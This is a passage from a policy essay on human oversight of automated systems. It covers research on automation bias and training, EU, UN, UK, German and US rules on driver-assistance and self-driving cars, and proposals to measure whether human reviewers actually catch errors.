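The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed evidence from aviation and the laboratory in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

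Even if training cannot prevent overreliance on automation, it may reduce it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, asked 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with the help of software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the software give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. Experiencing a system's failures therefore seems to teach people more than being told that it can fail.

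The effect of training also depends on the kind of error. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) studied people who worked with automated aids, alone or in pairs. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gives no warning. Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error.

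If the result holds outside the laboratory, bias training should help people who make decisions, such as loan officers, more than people who monitor systems, such as Level 2 drivers.

Some driver-assistance systems fail often enough that drivers get practice at intervening without any training. In 2022, the American Automobile Association tested five Level 2 systems on the road and found problems such as leaving the lane or failing to slow down about once every eight miles. As the systems improve, drivers will get less of this practice, and training would have to replace it.

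### Training people to use AI advice

Trials with AI decision aids show similar limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those who received only sound advice scored about 85% on average, while those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped. But the bias remained after the training, as it did after the warnings and examples of mistakes in the knee-scan study.

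He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave people a tutorial that revealed their own mistakes and showed that the AI's advice was fallible. People who had overestimated their own ability then relied on the AI more appropriately, but the tutorial may have made those who had underestimated themselves rely on it less appropriately.

Training can make a reviewer better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or it can simply make her more suspicious. The reviewer in the earlier example sees 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and detects 60% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A course on automation bias might make her override more often but no better at telling the two apart. If she then detects 75% of the errors, her false-alarm rate rises to about 11% on the same bell-curve model. She misses 50 errors and wrongly rejects about 1,080 correct outputs, so her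 wrong decisions rise from 570 to about 1,130.

A course that taught her which outputs tend to be wrong could have the opposite effect. If she detected 75% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the total would fall from the original 200 errors to 148. Teaching staff where a particular system fails is therefore more useful than a general warning about trusting computers, especially when the system is usually right.

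### Lack of knowledge or lack of attention?

If a driver were asked, just before the system fails, what it cannot do, his answer would help show whether he lacks knowledge or attention. Training could help if he doesn't know, but if he knows and isn't watching, he lacks attention.

The fatal crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation point mainly to inattention. In those on which the agency based its conclusions, the Tesla hit something in its path, and drivers do not need training to know that they should avoid a stopped lorry. The San Antonio driver had a lot of experience with his car but did not keep his eyes on the road.

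Knowledge might have prevented more of the other crashes. Some drivers might have left Autopilot off on wet roads if they had understood the risk of losing grip. Training might also have taught drivers to recognise when they had accidentally cancelled Autosteer, although a driver who understands the display can still fail to look at it.

The two causes also interact, because people watch a system less closely when they believe it needs less watching. If the San Antonio driver had known that his car ignored some stationary vehicles at high speed, he might have looked up more. But Ford's manual did not mention this limit, so training based on the manual could not have taught it to him. According to CBT News, a car-trade outlet, an IIHS survey found both problems among owners. About 40% of people who used Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said the system had locked them out for not paying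 attention, and Harkey said that early adopters still understood the technology's limits poorly.

### Why overseers still need training

Training can be necessary even if it is not sufficient, because an attentive overseer who does not know what a wrong output looks like will let it through. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could doubt faulty scores because they also had the families' records and knew how to read them.

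Knowledge helps most when a person can act on it in advance, because that takes little vigilance. A driver can decide before setting off not to use Level 2 in fog. A loan officer who learns that the system confuses applicants with the same name can check every file with a common surname. If 20 of her 400 daily files have one and each check takes three minutes, the checks take an hour, and she does not have to stay suspicious of the other 380.

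Changing the system may do more than further training to keep people attentive. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of owners of two kinds of car: those that share the steering when the driver steers, and those that stop centring the car in its lane. The results suggest that sharing may keep drivers more involved, although the survey cannot rule out that the difference arises because different kinds of people buy different cars. Tesla's recall in December 2023 relied mainly on stronger warnings.

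Removing the "sufficient level" standard from Article 4 may therefore matter less for oversight than it appears to. Employers could have met the old standard with a written test, and the driving experiments found that knowing more did not reliably lead to better decisions. The greater danger is that employers treat training as a substitute for review time and good design. If a bank trains its officers and then gives them 72 seconds per file, the training record will make it easier to blame an officer for missing an error she knew how to find but had no time to look for.

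## Does the EU AI Act cover driver assistance in cars?

The human-oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to makers of credit-scoring tools but not to makers of Level 2 cars. Carmakers must instead follow vehicle law, which has its own rules on keeping the driver attentive.

### How the Act sets cars aside

Annex I of the Act lists product-safety laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in products covered by Section A, such as medical devices. Section B mainly covers transport, including aircraft, trains, ships' equipment, tractors and motor vehicles.

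Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, chiefly the rule that classifies such systems as high-risk, the articles that amend the transport laws, and the provision on the Commission's reviews of the Act. Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26 do not apply.

The Act treats a part as a safety component if its failure endangers people, which fits a system that steers at motorway speed. Cars also need type approval, a certification that a model meets technical rules before anyone may sell it, and this counts as a third-party assessment. A Level 2 system can therefore be classified as high-risk, even though its maker may owe no oversight duty under the Act.

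According to the Act's recitals, the legislator did not want to interfere with existing transport authorities and procedures. Vehicle authorities were testing cars long before the AI Act, and a second set of assessors could have reached conflicting conclusions.

### What "taken into account" means

The Act influences vehicle law indirectly. Article 107 adds a paragraph to Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on type approval. When the Commission adopts delegated acts (detailed rules made under a law) on AI systems that are safety components, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account". Article 109 adds a similar instruction to Regulation 2019/2144, on the general safety of vehicles.

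The instruction requires the Commission to consider human oversight when it writes the rules, but the Commission may presumably adapt a requirement to cars or leave it out for good reason. Because the instruction applies only to the Commission, a carmaker cannot breach it, and a crash victim could hardly rely on it to sue one. A court might strike down a rule if the Commission had ignored oversight completely, but this would be a slow and uncertain way to improve a car's attention checks.

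The second amendment has little effect on Level 2 because it belongs to an article on automated vehicles, which can drive for a time without continuous supervision (Level 3 and above). The first could affect Level 2, but much of the technical detail comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU applies UNECE's vehicle regulations, but the AI Act has no authority over UNECE.

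The Commission does not appear to have adopted any rule on Level 2 under this instruction yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed Article 14, appears to have left cars in Section B. In late 2026 the Commission was still handling the best-known Level 2 application, Tesla's, under Regulation 2018/858.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has been in force since 22 September 2024. It covers "driver control assistance systems", which assist with both steering and speed and correspond to Level 2. A manufacturer must satisfy a national approval authority before selling a car with such a system under the regulation.

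The first version of the UN regulation required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. According to *New UN regulation paves the way*, a summary by the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO, the car must also monitor whether the driver is looking at the road and trigger alarms after five seconds if not. The manufacturer must make sure drivers understand what the system can do and do not overestimate it.

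The warnings escalate in a fixed order, with a maximum time for each step. The car first prompts the driver to put their hands back on the wheel or their eyes back on the road, then repeats the prompt more insistently. If that fails, it warns the driver to take back control. A driver who still does not respond counts as unavailable, and the car slows to a stop. Drivers who are repeatedly inattentive cannot use the system again until they next start the car.

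Article 14 of the AI Act contains nothing so specific. But Ford's cameras also used a five-second limit in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, and both drivers still registered as attentive just before impact. A time limit on looking away protects people only if brief glances do not reset it and the camera can tell what the driver is looking at.

The regulation covers assistance with braking, accelerating and overtaking. At first the driver had to start or confirm a manoeuvre such as a lane change, which gave them a reason to check the mirrors. Regulators have since relaxed the rules. The Dutch vehicle authority says BMW has approval for hands-off motorway driving combined with automated lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a proposal of April 2026 would let cars omit prompts to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

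Hands-off driving removes one of the two signals a car can use to check its driver. The loss may be small, since drivers can hold the wheel without watching the road, as the Tesla crashes at emergency scenes showed. Letting the car start manoeuvres is probably the more important change, because the driver then has to notice when a manoeuvre the car has started is a mistake.

After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-critical incidents to the authority and also send it a report at least once a year. An authority that used these reports well would learn about near misses as well as crashes, which is evidence that NHTSA lacked.

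### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. NHTSA is investigating the US version, a Level 2 system, but RDW says the European software is different and not comparable.

In its statement on the approval, RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are available. The system warns inattentive drivers, who then have to show that they are paying attention. Drivers who remain inattentive temporarily cannot switch the system on.

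This approval required more than Regulation 171. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements under that regulation and under exemptions in Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858. Article 39 allows an authority to approve new technology that existing rules do not permit, if it is at least as safe. Until the Commission authorises the exemption for the whole EU, the approval is valid only in the country that granted it and in any others that choose to recognise it.

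RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes the evidence for the approval. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD, and compared test vehicles with FSD to recent Teslas without it.

The explanation came after Reuters reported that Tesla had given the Dutch and Swedish regulators safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW replied that it had checked Tesla's data and statistical analysis and had not relied on them alone. However, in April RDW had said that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other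 driver assistance systems", and in June it changed this to "at least as safe as".

The test programme may reveal little about how ordinary owners supervise the system. Electrek reported that it included more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs, which suggests that Tesla's own staff often sat behind the wheel. An owner who has used the system without trouble for months may watch it much less closely than a professional tester, who expects it to make mistakes.

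RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". If ordinary drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, they would average 0.12 fatal crashes over that distance, and the chance of none would be about 89%. If FSD tripled the risk, the chance would still be about 70%. The record so far is therefore reassuring about common faults, but it cannot show whether fatal crashes are more or less frequent with FSD.

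Another limit of the crash-rate comparison is that it measures the car and driver together, so a system could pass because its software had improved, even if its drivers were watching less. Neither of RDW's statements gives the number of errors the system made or the share that drivers corrected.

### Conditions added after the approval

RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In November 2026, after other countries objected, it approved further changes. The first lets drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) calculates that the car's theoretical maximum on a French motorway with a 130 km/h limit would fall from 195 to 143 km/h.

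Germany obtained the 10% limit from Tesla before agreeing to support EU-wide approval. Tesla also renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in the car's display and manual because the German transport ministry considered "Full Self-Driving" somewhat misleading, much as NHTSA had objected to "Autopilot".

The second set of changes directly affected supervision. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, the car must warn inattentive drivers earlier, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. If a driver is distracted during a manoeuvre, the car immediately records a full violation. RDW tested the update on its track and on public roads and found no adverse effects.

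These changes make supervision stricter where a mistake leaves the least time to react. They also suggest that the original attention checks, which RDW had described as strict in April, did not satisfy everyone. An authority can tighten such checks within months because the manufacturer sends the new rules to cars as a software update. Checks on a credit-scoring tool could be tightened the same way, but Article 14 of the AI Act gives authorities no equivalent list of settings to negotiate.

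### What other member states have decided

By late November 2026, eleven countries had recognised the Dutch approval. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) lists them as Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, Czechia, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. France has been testing the system on its roads since September and has not announced a position.

The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, in which the member states vote, decides whether to approve the system for the whole EU. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Together with the Netherlands, the countries that already allow the system have 28.6% of that population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, short of both thresholds. A country that has recognised the national approval may still vote against EU-wide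 approval.

The committee has met twice without voting and may vote on 15 December 2026. According to a Commission letter cited in Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, all the parties still think technical changes are necessary before approval. If the proposal fails, the national approvals expire after six months.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objects to the procedure as well as the system. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* notes that if the Commission authorises an exemption, Article 40 of Regulation 2018/858 requires it to take steps to adapt the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. A committee that meets behind closed doors could therefore set policy for every carmaker by voting on one company's product.

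That criticism is reasonable, but the national authorities' concerns did lead to lower speed margins and earlier warnings, so the process has not simply favoured Tesla. Secrecy is a bigger problem for the evidence. RDW says it cannot always disclose information that manufacturers regard as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check how well drivers supervised the cars in its tests.

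### The United States and China

The United States has no federal standard for attention checks in Level 2 systems. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them only afterwards. UA.News reports that US drivers have been able to use FSD hands-free at any speed since 2024, when Tesla switched to monitoring them with the cabin camera. Tesla CEO Elon Musk told shareholders that the company would soon effectively allow drivers to text while using FSD. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain that claim and others. Forty-nine states prohibit texting while driving.

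The American system is less strict before sale, but it has produced most of the public evidence about how supervision fails. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* notes that several European countries already allow hands-off motorway driving with Ford's BlueCruise, the system in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, and that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to examine its performance. Prior approval can keep a bad design off the road, but it is less useful for finding out what happens once drivers are used to a design that passed.

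China has proposed a mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft for comment in September 2025, several months after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had warned its driver only seconds before it hit a motorway barrier. The draft would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and to temporarily block drivers who ignore the warnings from using the system. It would apply to new models from January 2027. The draft is not binding, and its limits could change before adoption. Its approach is much closer to Europe's than to that of the United States.

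### Is vehicle law stricter than Article 14?

European vehicle law is stricter than Article 14 about checking that the person appears attentive. The table compares the two with the American rules.

| | AI Act, high-risk desk systems | EU approval of Level 2 | United States, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before sale | Usually the provider | A national authority | The manufacturer |
| Duty to monitor the person's attention | None stated | Yes | No federal standard |
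| Response to inattention | None stated | Warnings, then a stop | The manufacturer decides |
| Reports after sale | Serious incidents | Safety-critical incidents and regular reports | Certain crashes |
| Duty to measure the share of errors caught | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Article 14 requires the provider of loan-approval software to enable the loan officer using it to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require the software to detect that she has stopped reading the files. She could approve 50 in a minute without the software having to react. In a car, a similar lapse in attention should trigger a warning within seconds.

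The difference is partly justified, because a bank can usually reopen a wrongly refused loan application. Attention is also easier to monitor in a car, where the driver has to look at the road. A loan officer may be thinking carefully while looking out of the window, so using a camera to penalize her for looking away would be intrusive and probably useless. The time she spends on each file and the documents she opens would be better signs of attention, though she could open a document without reading it.

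Article 14 could prove stricter than Regulation 171 in the results it demands. It requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, so under the stricter reading an authority could object to a tool whose users passed every attention check but missed most of its errors. Under Regulation 171, a car that monitors gaze and escalates its warnings correctly has met the specific rules on attention. Regulators could still act against the car, but only after crashes or the manufacturer's reports pointed to a serious risk.

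If the Commission took Article 14 into account when writing rules for Level 2, it would have little reason to add another general duty to keep the driver informed, since Regulation 171 already has one. It could instead require manufacturers to show how often ordinary drivers who have used the system for months notice its errors in time.

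## What happens when the law ends the driver's duty to watch?

European rules on Level 2 keep the driver responsible and require the car to check that the driver is watching. For cars that can drive themselves for part of a journey, some legislators have instead ended the duty to watch. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that advise on law reform in Britain, argued that because people are poor at monitoring a task they are not doing themselves, the law should not hold them accountable for failing to notice a problem. The commissions wanted a clear line between systems that need a person's attention and those that do not.

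The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which applies in Great Britain, sets out when a driver's duty to watch ends. It became law on 20 May 2024, but most of it is not yet in force.

### The self-driving test

A car passes the Act's "self-driving test" if it was designed or adapted to travel autonomously using one of its features and can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only with an attentive driver therefore fails the test, even if it rarely goes wrong.

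The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car could pass on dry motorways and fail in towns. The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise the car. The authorisation must specify where and when each self-driving feature may operate and how it switches on and off. The car also needs separate type approval.

The minister cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The June 2026 draft has ten principles, including responding to hazards proactively and driving autonomously only within the system's design limits, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026).

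The draft describes behaviour and sets no numerical targets. The trade association techUK welcomed that choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but the lack of targets may make compliance harder to judge. The Law Commissions had insisted that the standard be measurable, though they accepted that this would not be easy. They also thought an average was not enough, because a fall in total casualties could hide a greater risk to cyclists or pedestrians.

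### The user-in-charge and the immunity

Some self-driving features need a person in the driving seat who can take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". Others don't, and a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* compares the first kind to Level 3 and the second to Levels 4 and 5.

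While the feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the way the car drives breaks the law, for example by speeding or running a red light. In other respects the law still treats the user as the driver, so they must be insured and fit to drive. They may use a screen for other things if it switches off when they need to take over, but using a handheld phone remains illegal, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). The Law Commissions recommended that users not be allowed to sleep.

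In a criminal case, the person claiming the immunity has to prove they were the user-in-charge at the time. Most of the evidence will probably be in the car's records, so their defence may depend on data held by a company with its own interest in the outcome.

### When the immunity ends

Under the Act, a transition demand gives the user a set period to take control. Where the rules require a car to be able to issue one, the Act sets five objectives for those rules. Anyone who might legally be the user, including disabled people, must be able to perceive the demand. The period must be long enough for them to prepare and take over, and the car must keep driving safely throughout it. When it ends, the car must give a second signal, and it must deal safely with a user who has not responded.

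The immunity ends with the transition period, whether or not the user has touched the wheel, except for an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive user. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, a badly parked car that the user walks away from, or a user who tampers with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised conditions.

If the user takes over early and something the car did beforehand leads to an offence, the user is still immune unless they drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances. Someone who takes the wheel two seconds before an unavoidable collision is therefore not to blame for it.

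The Law Commissions argued that users should have to respond only to a proper transition demand. Under the SAE standard, users are also expected to react to evident failures such as a burst tyre, and under French law to emergency vehicles. The commissions thought this was too much to expect of people who had been told they need not pay attention. Even attentive drivers often cannot control a car after a tyre bursts, and someone playing loud music may not hear a siren. A car that cannot cope with a flood or an ambulance must detect this and either issue a demand or stop safely.

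### What the company answers for

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or developer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test, and it must be financially sound and of good repute.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, anything the car does that would be an offence had a person been driving is treated as a traffic infraction. Without having to show that anyone was careless, the minister can order the company to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Unlike a fine on one motorist, an order to correct the software can change every car that uses it.

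The harshest penalties are for hiding safety problems. A company that gives the minister false safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, commits an offence, and so does a senior manager who consents to it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

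Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer must compensate crash victims directly, so they do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The Act also creates inspectors who, like air-accident investigators, investigate incidents without assigning blame. They cover authorised cars, so they would not normally investigate crashes like those of the Level 2 Fords in the United States.

### Protected words and the timetable

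The Act also restricts how companies may describe cars that have not passed the test. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) describes regulations, laid before Parliament on 7 July 2026, that reserve eight terms for vehicles the government has authorised or listed as able to drive themselves. The terms include "self-driving", "driverless" and "drive itself". Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" contains one of them. "Autopilot" is not on the list, so action against that name would have to rely on a second offence, which covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself. Either offence can carry up to two years in prison.

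By June 2026 the provisions on authorisation, immunity and company sanctions were still not in force. The provisions on permits for automated passenger services took effect in May 2026, and a week later the government invited applications for pilot schemes. Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026) quotes Wayve, a British developer, calling its planned service "supervised", so a person will apparently still be watching.

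techUK expects the remaining consultation around the turn of the year. The government aims to have the detailed rules by the second half of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. Until the immunity takes effect, no motorist in Britain can claim it.

### Germany and Texas

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let the driver of a highly automated car turn away from the traffic and the controls. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the car signals them to, or if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

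The Law Commissions rejected the second trigger for Britain because it leaves the driver partly responsible for noticing problems. If heavy snow starts while the driver is watching a film, a court might have to decide whether the snow was obvious to someone who was allowed not to watch the road. German law still counts this person as the driver, and the vehicle's registered keeper, usually its owner, is liable to crash victims regardless of fault.

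A 2021 German law requires driverless vehicles in approved areas to have a human "technical supervisor". The supervisor can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle stops in a safe position, proposes a way round and waits for approval.

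The supervisor's job suits human abilities better than a Level 2 driver's does. The vehicle alerts the supervisor, who usually has time to think when the vehicle is stationary. However, the vehicle will not send an alert about a problem it has failed to recognise, such as a pedestrian it has not detected.

A 2017 Texas law made the owner of an automated driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law, whether or not the owner was in the vehicle. The law did not first set a standard for the system's driving or require the state to approve its safety. Texas has since added an authorisation requirement for commercial driverless vehicles.

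### The few Level 3 cars that people could buy

Only a few carmakers have offered Level 3 to private customers in Europe, Japan or the United States, and only within narrow limits.

| System | Where | Offered from | Top speed in Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Motorways in Japan; 100 leased cars | 2021 | 50 km/h |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Motorways in Germany | 2022 | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h |
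| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Freeways in California and Nevada | 2023 | 60 km/h |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Motorways in Germany | 2024 | 60 km/h |

A car limited to 60 km/h on a motorway can drive itself only in slow traffic. The low speed also makes it much easier to do without the driver, because a car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h but 139 metres from 120 km/h.

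Mercedes was the first company to sell a Level 3 system in the United States. In January 2026, electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* reported that Mercedes had paused the programme. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. WardsAuto reports that the facelifted flagship S-Class will instead have what Mercedes calls a "Level 2++" system in the US, while engineers work on a future Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

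These cars probably covered too few kilometres, at speeds too low, to show whether ending the duty to watch makes driving safer. But Drive Pilot's history shows that a carmaker can meet the legal requirements for Level 3 and still decide that the product is not worth selling.

### The takeover problem returns

A user-in-charge no longer has to notice silent failures, which removes the hardest part of a Level 2 driver's job, but they still have to respond to a transition demand, perhaps after an hour of watching a film. The Act does not say how long the transition period must be. In 2022 the Law Commissions found no clear evidence on how long people need to take over, though reviews suggested that ten seconds might be adequate. The Department for Transport has asked whether to set a minimum similar to the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157.

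Any fixed handover period will be too short for some users. In one simulator experiment, drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle, so a user who takes the wheel after eight seconds could be legally responsible for the driving well before they can steer normally. A longer period would help, but the car would have to keep driving itself safely for all of it, in conditions it has just warned it will soon be unable to handle.

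According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*, the draft safety principles concern whether the car drives safely by itself and do not cover handing control back. They leave that problem to other rules, so a car could meet a demanding standard for its own driving while its handovers remained dangerous.

The best protection is the requirement that the car deal safely with a user who does not respond. If users fail to respond to one in 1,000 demands to take over, a fleet that issues a million a year will have 1,000 cases in which only the car can prevent a crash. The designer has to make those cases safe without relying on the user. European Level 2 rules now also require a car to slow to a stop if its driver stays unresponsive, but they do not require it to drive safely without supervision until then.

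### Staying at Level 2

The Act does not require companies to apply for authorisation. If a company tells drivers to keep watching, its system counts as driver assistance, and the driver is responsible for traffic offences committed while it is in use. The company could sell the same software as self-driving, but the software would then have to pass the self-driving test, and the company would be subject to the minister's sanctions. A Level 2 system can also be more useful to buyers because it can work at full motorway speed and on many more roads.

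This gives companies a reason to keep very capable systems at Level 2, where people are worst at supervising them. Mercedes's switch from Level 3 to "Level 2++" is consistent with that incentive, although reports of the decision mention cost and usability, not liability. The Level 2 label does not fully protect a company from liability, as the *Benavides* verdict against Tesla shows.

The marketing offences remove some of the benefit of staying at Level 2, since the company cannot advertise its car as self-driving. But drivers who come to trust a car from experience may stop watching the road however the car is advertised. Legislators could require authorisation for any system that ordinary drivers demonstrably fail to supervise, whatever its maker intends. Authorities would then need evidence on how well drivers supervise each system, which they do not currently collect.

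### Removing the reviewer from other AI decisions

The same arrangement could apply to office decisions such as lending. A bank could refuse loans without a clerk confirming each refusal if its system had met a published standard, a named company was responsible for the system's errors, and applicants could contest the result before a person with enough time to hear them.

The case for removing a human reviewer is strongest where she reviews decisions in name only. Such a reviewer catches few errors, and her presence can deprive applicants of their safeguards under the GDPR. Removing her would make it clear that the decisions are automated, and the bank could give her more useful work.

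The benefit of reviewing only contested refusals depends on how many wrongly refused applicants contest. Suppose the system refuses 400 applicants a day, 40 of them wrongly. An officer who reviews every refusal has 72 seconds for each and, as in the earlier example, catches 15% of the errors, or six a day. If she reviews only the 80 refusals that applicants contest, she has six minutes for each and catches 60% of the errors among them. She will still catch six errors a day if ten of the 40 wrongly refused applicants contest, and 12 if 20 do. If only four do, she will catch two or three, and applicants will be worse off than if she had reviewed every refusal.

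A right to contest needs clear notice, a usable explanation and an easy procedure. It favours people who suspect an error and have the confidence and time to complain, whereas even a hurried reviewer looks at every file.

Proving that a system meets the standard would also be harder than for cars, because a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of applicants whom the system would refuse and see how many repay, but this costs money and would be unacceptable for decisions such as releasing prisoners. Part of the British approach to traffic infractions would transfer more easily. A regulator could ask whether a decision would have been unlawful if an officer had made it, ignoring what the officer might have intended. This would suit discrimination rules, many of which already cover effects.

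The UK has different safeguards for automated decisions and self-driving cars. Its data-protection law now generally lets organisations make significant decisions automatically if people can contest them, but it does not require the system to pass a test first or an authorised company to answer for it. The Act will give British motorists both protections once it is fully in force.

### Are people owed a human judgment?

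Some decisions may call for human judgment however accurate the machine is. A person facing prison, deportation or the loss of a child has an interest in being heard by someone who can understand an unusual reason, be persuaded by it and answer for the result. A lower error rate does not satisfy that interest. The right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR reflects a similar interest.

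Some of the people the Law Commissions consulted said that the public wants drivers punished when their bad driving kills people, and would be unlikely to accept a machine that drove equally badly. On this view, it matters whether someone can be held to account, as well as how many people die.

This objection is a good reason to keep judges and caseworkers, but it does not justify nominal reviewers. A clerk who confirms 400 refusals a day does not hear anyone out or weigh unusual reasons. Anyone who believes people are owed a human judgment should object to this role at least as strongly as someone who cares only about accuracy.

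The two sides still disagree about which decisions need a person. Many people would probably accept an automated decision on a small loan if they could appeal it, but far fewer would accept an automated prison sentence. Evidence about error rates can inform that choice but cannot settle it. The commissions similarly called the acceptable level of risk on the roads "essentially a political question" for the government.

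Removing reviewers could also weaken appeals. Officers who no longer decide ordinary cases may lose the skill to judge contested ones, and an employer can cut the time for appeals just as it cut the time for reviews. Appeals could then become as nominal as the reviews they replaced, unless the law also protects the time, information and authority of the people who hear them.

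## How could a law require proof that overseers catch errors?

Neither the EU AI Act nor European vehicle law requires anyone to measure how many of a system's errors its overseer catches. Researchers have proposed several ways a law could require such evidence, and a few industries already collect similar evidence.

### What the evidence would have to show

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and the action that would avert it. She needs enough self-control to stay attentive, choose that action and carry it out. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning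 that she wants to reduce the risk.

Level 2 drivers mostly had the power to intervene and wanted to avoid a crash, but they lacked attention and sometimes knowledge. Intentions matter more in desk work, because the reviewer does not suffer from her own mistakes. Between 2016 and 2019 an Australian welfare agency used an automated system, Robodebt, to find and recover supposed overpayments. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), staff could in theory have understood and overridden the debt notices, but management's targets rewarded issuing more notices, and many staff processed them without proper review. The same staff might have caught most of the errors in a quiet test room, so a test has to reproduce the real job's targets and caseload.

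Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An overseer who lacks any of them is therefore not fully to blame for missing an error, and a failed test could protect her from becoming a "moral crumple zone".

*Keeping an Eye on AI* defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways to do so. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails. In error detection, she finds the system's mistakes and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either alone. Each needs a different test, so a law would have to specify which one it requires. A synergy standard would be very strict, since Vaccaro and her co-authors found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of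 the person or the AI alone.

### Trials before sale or adoption

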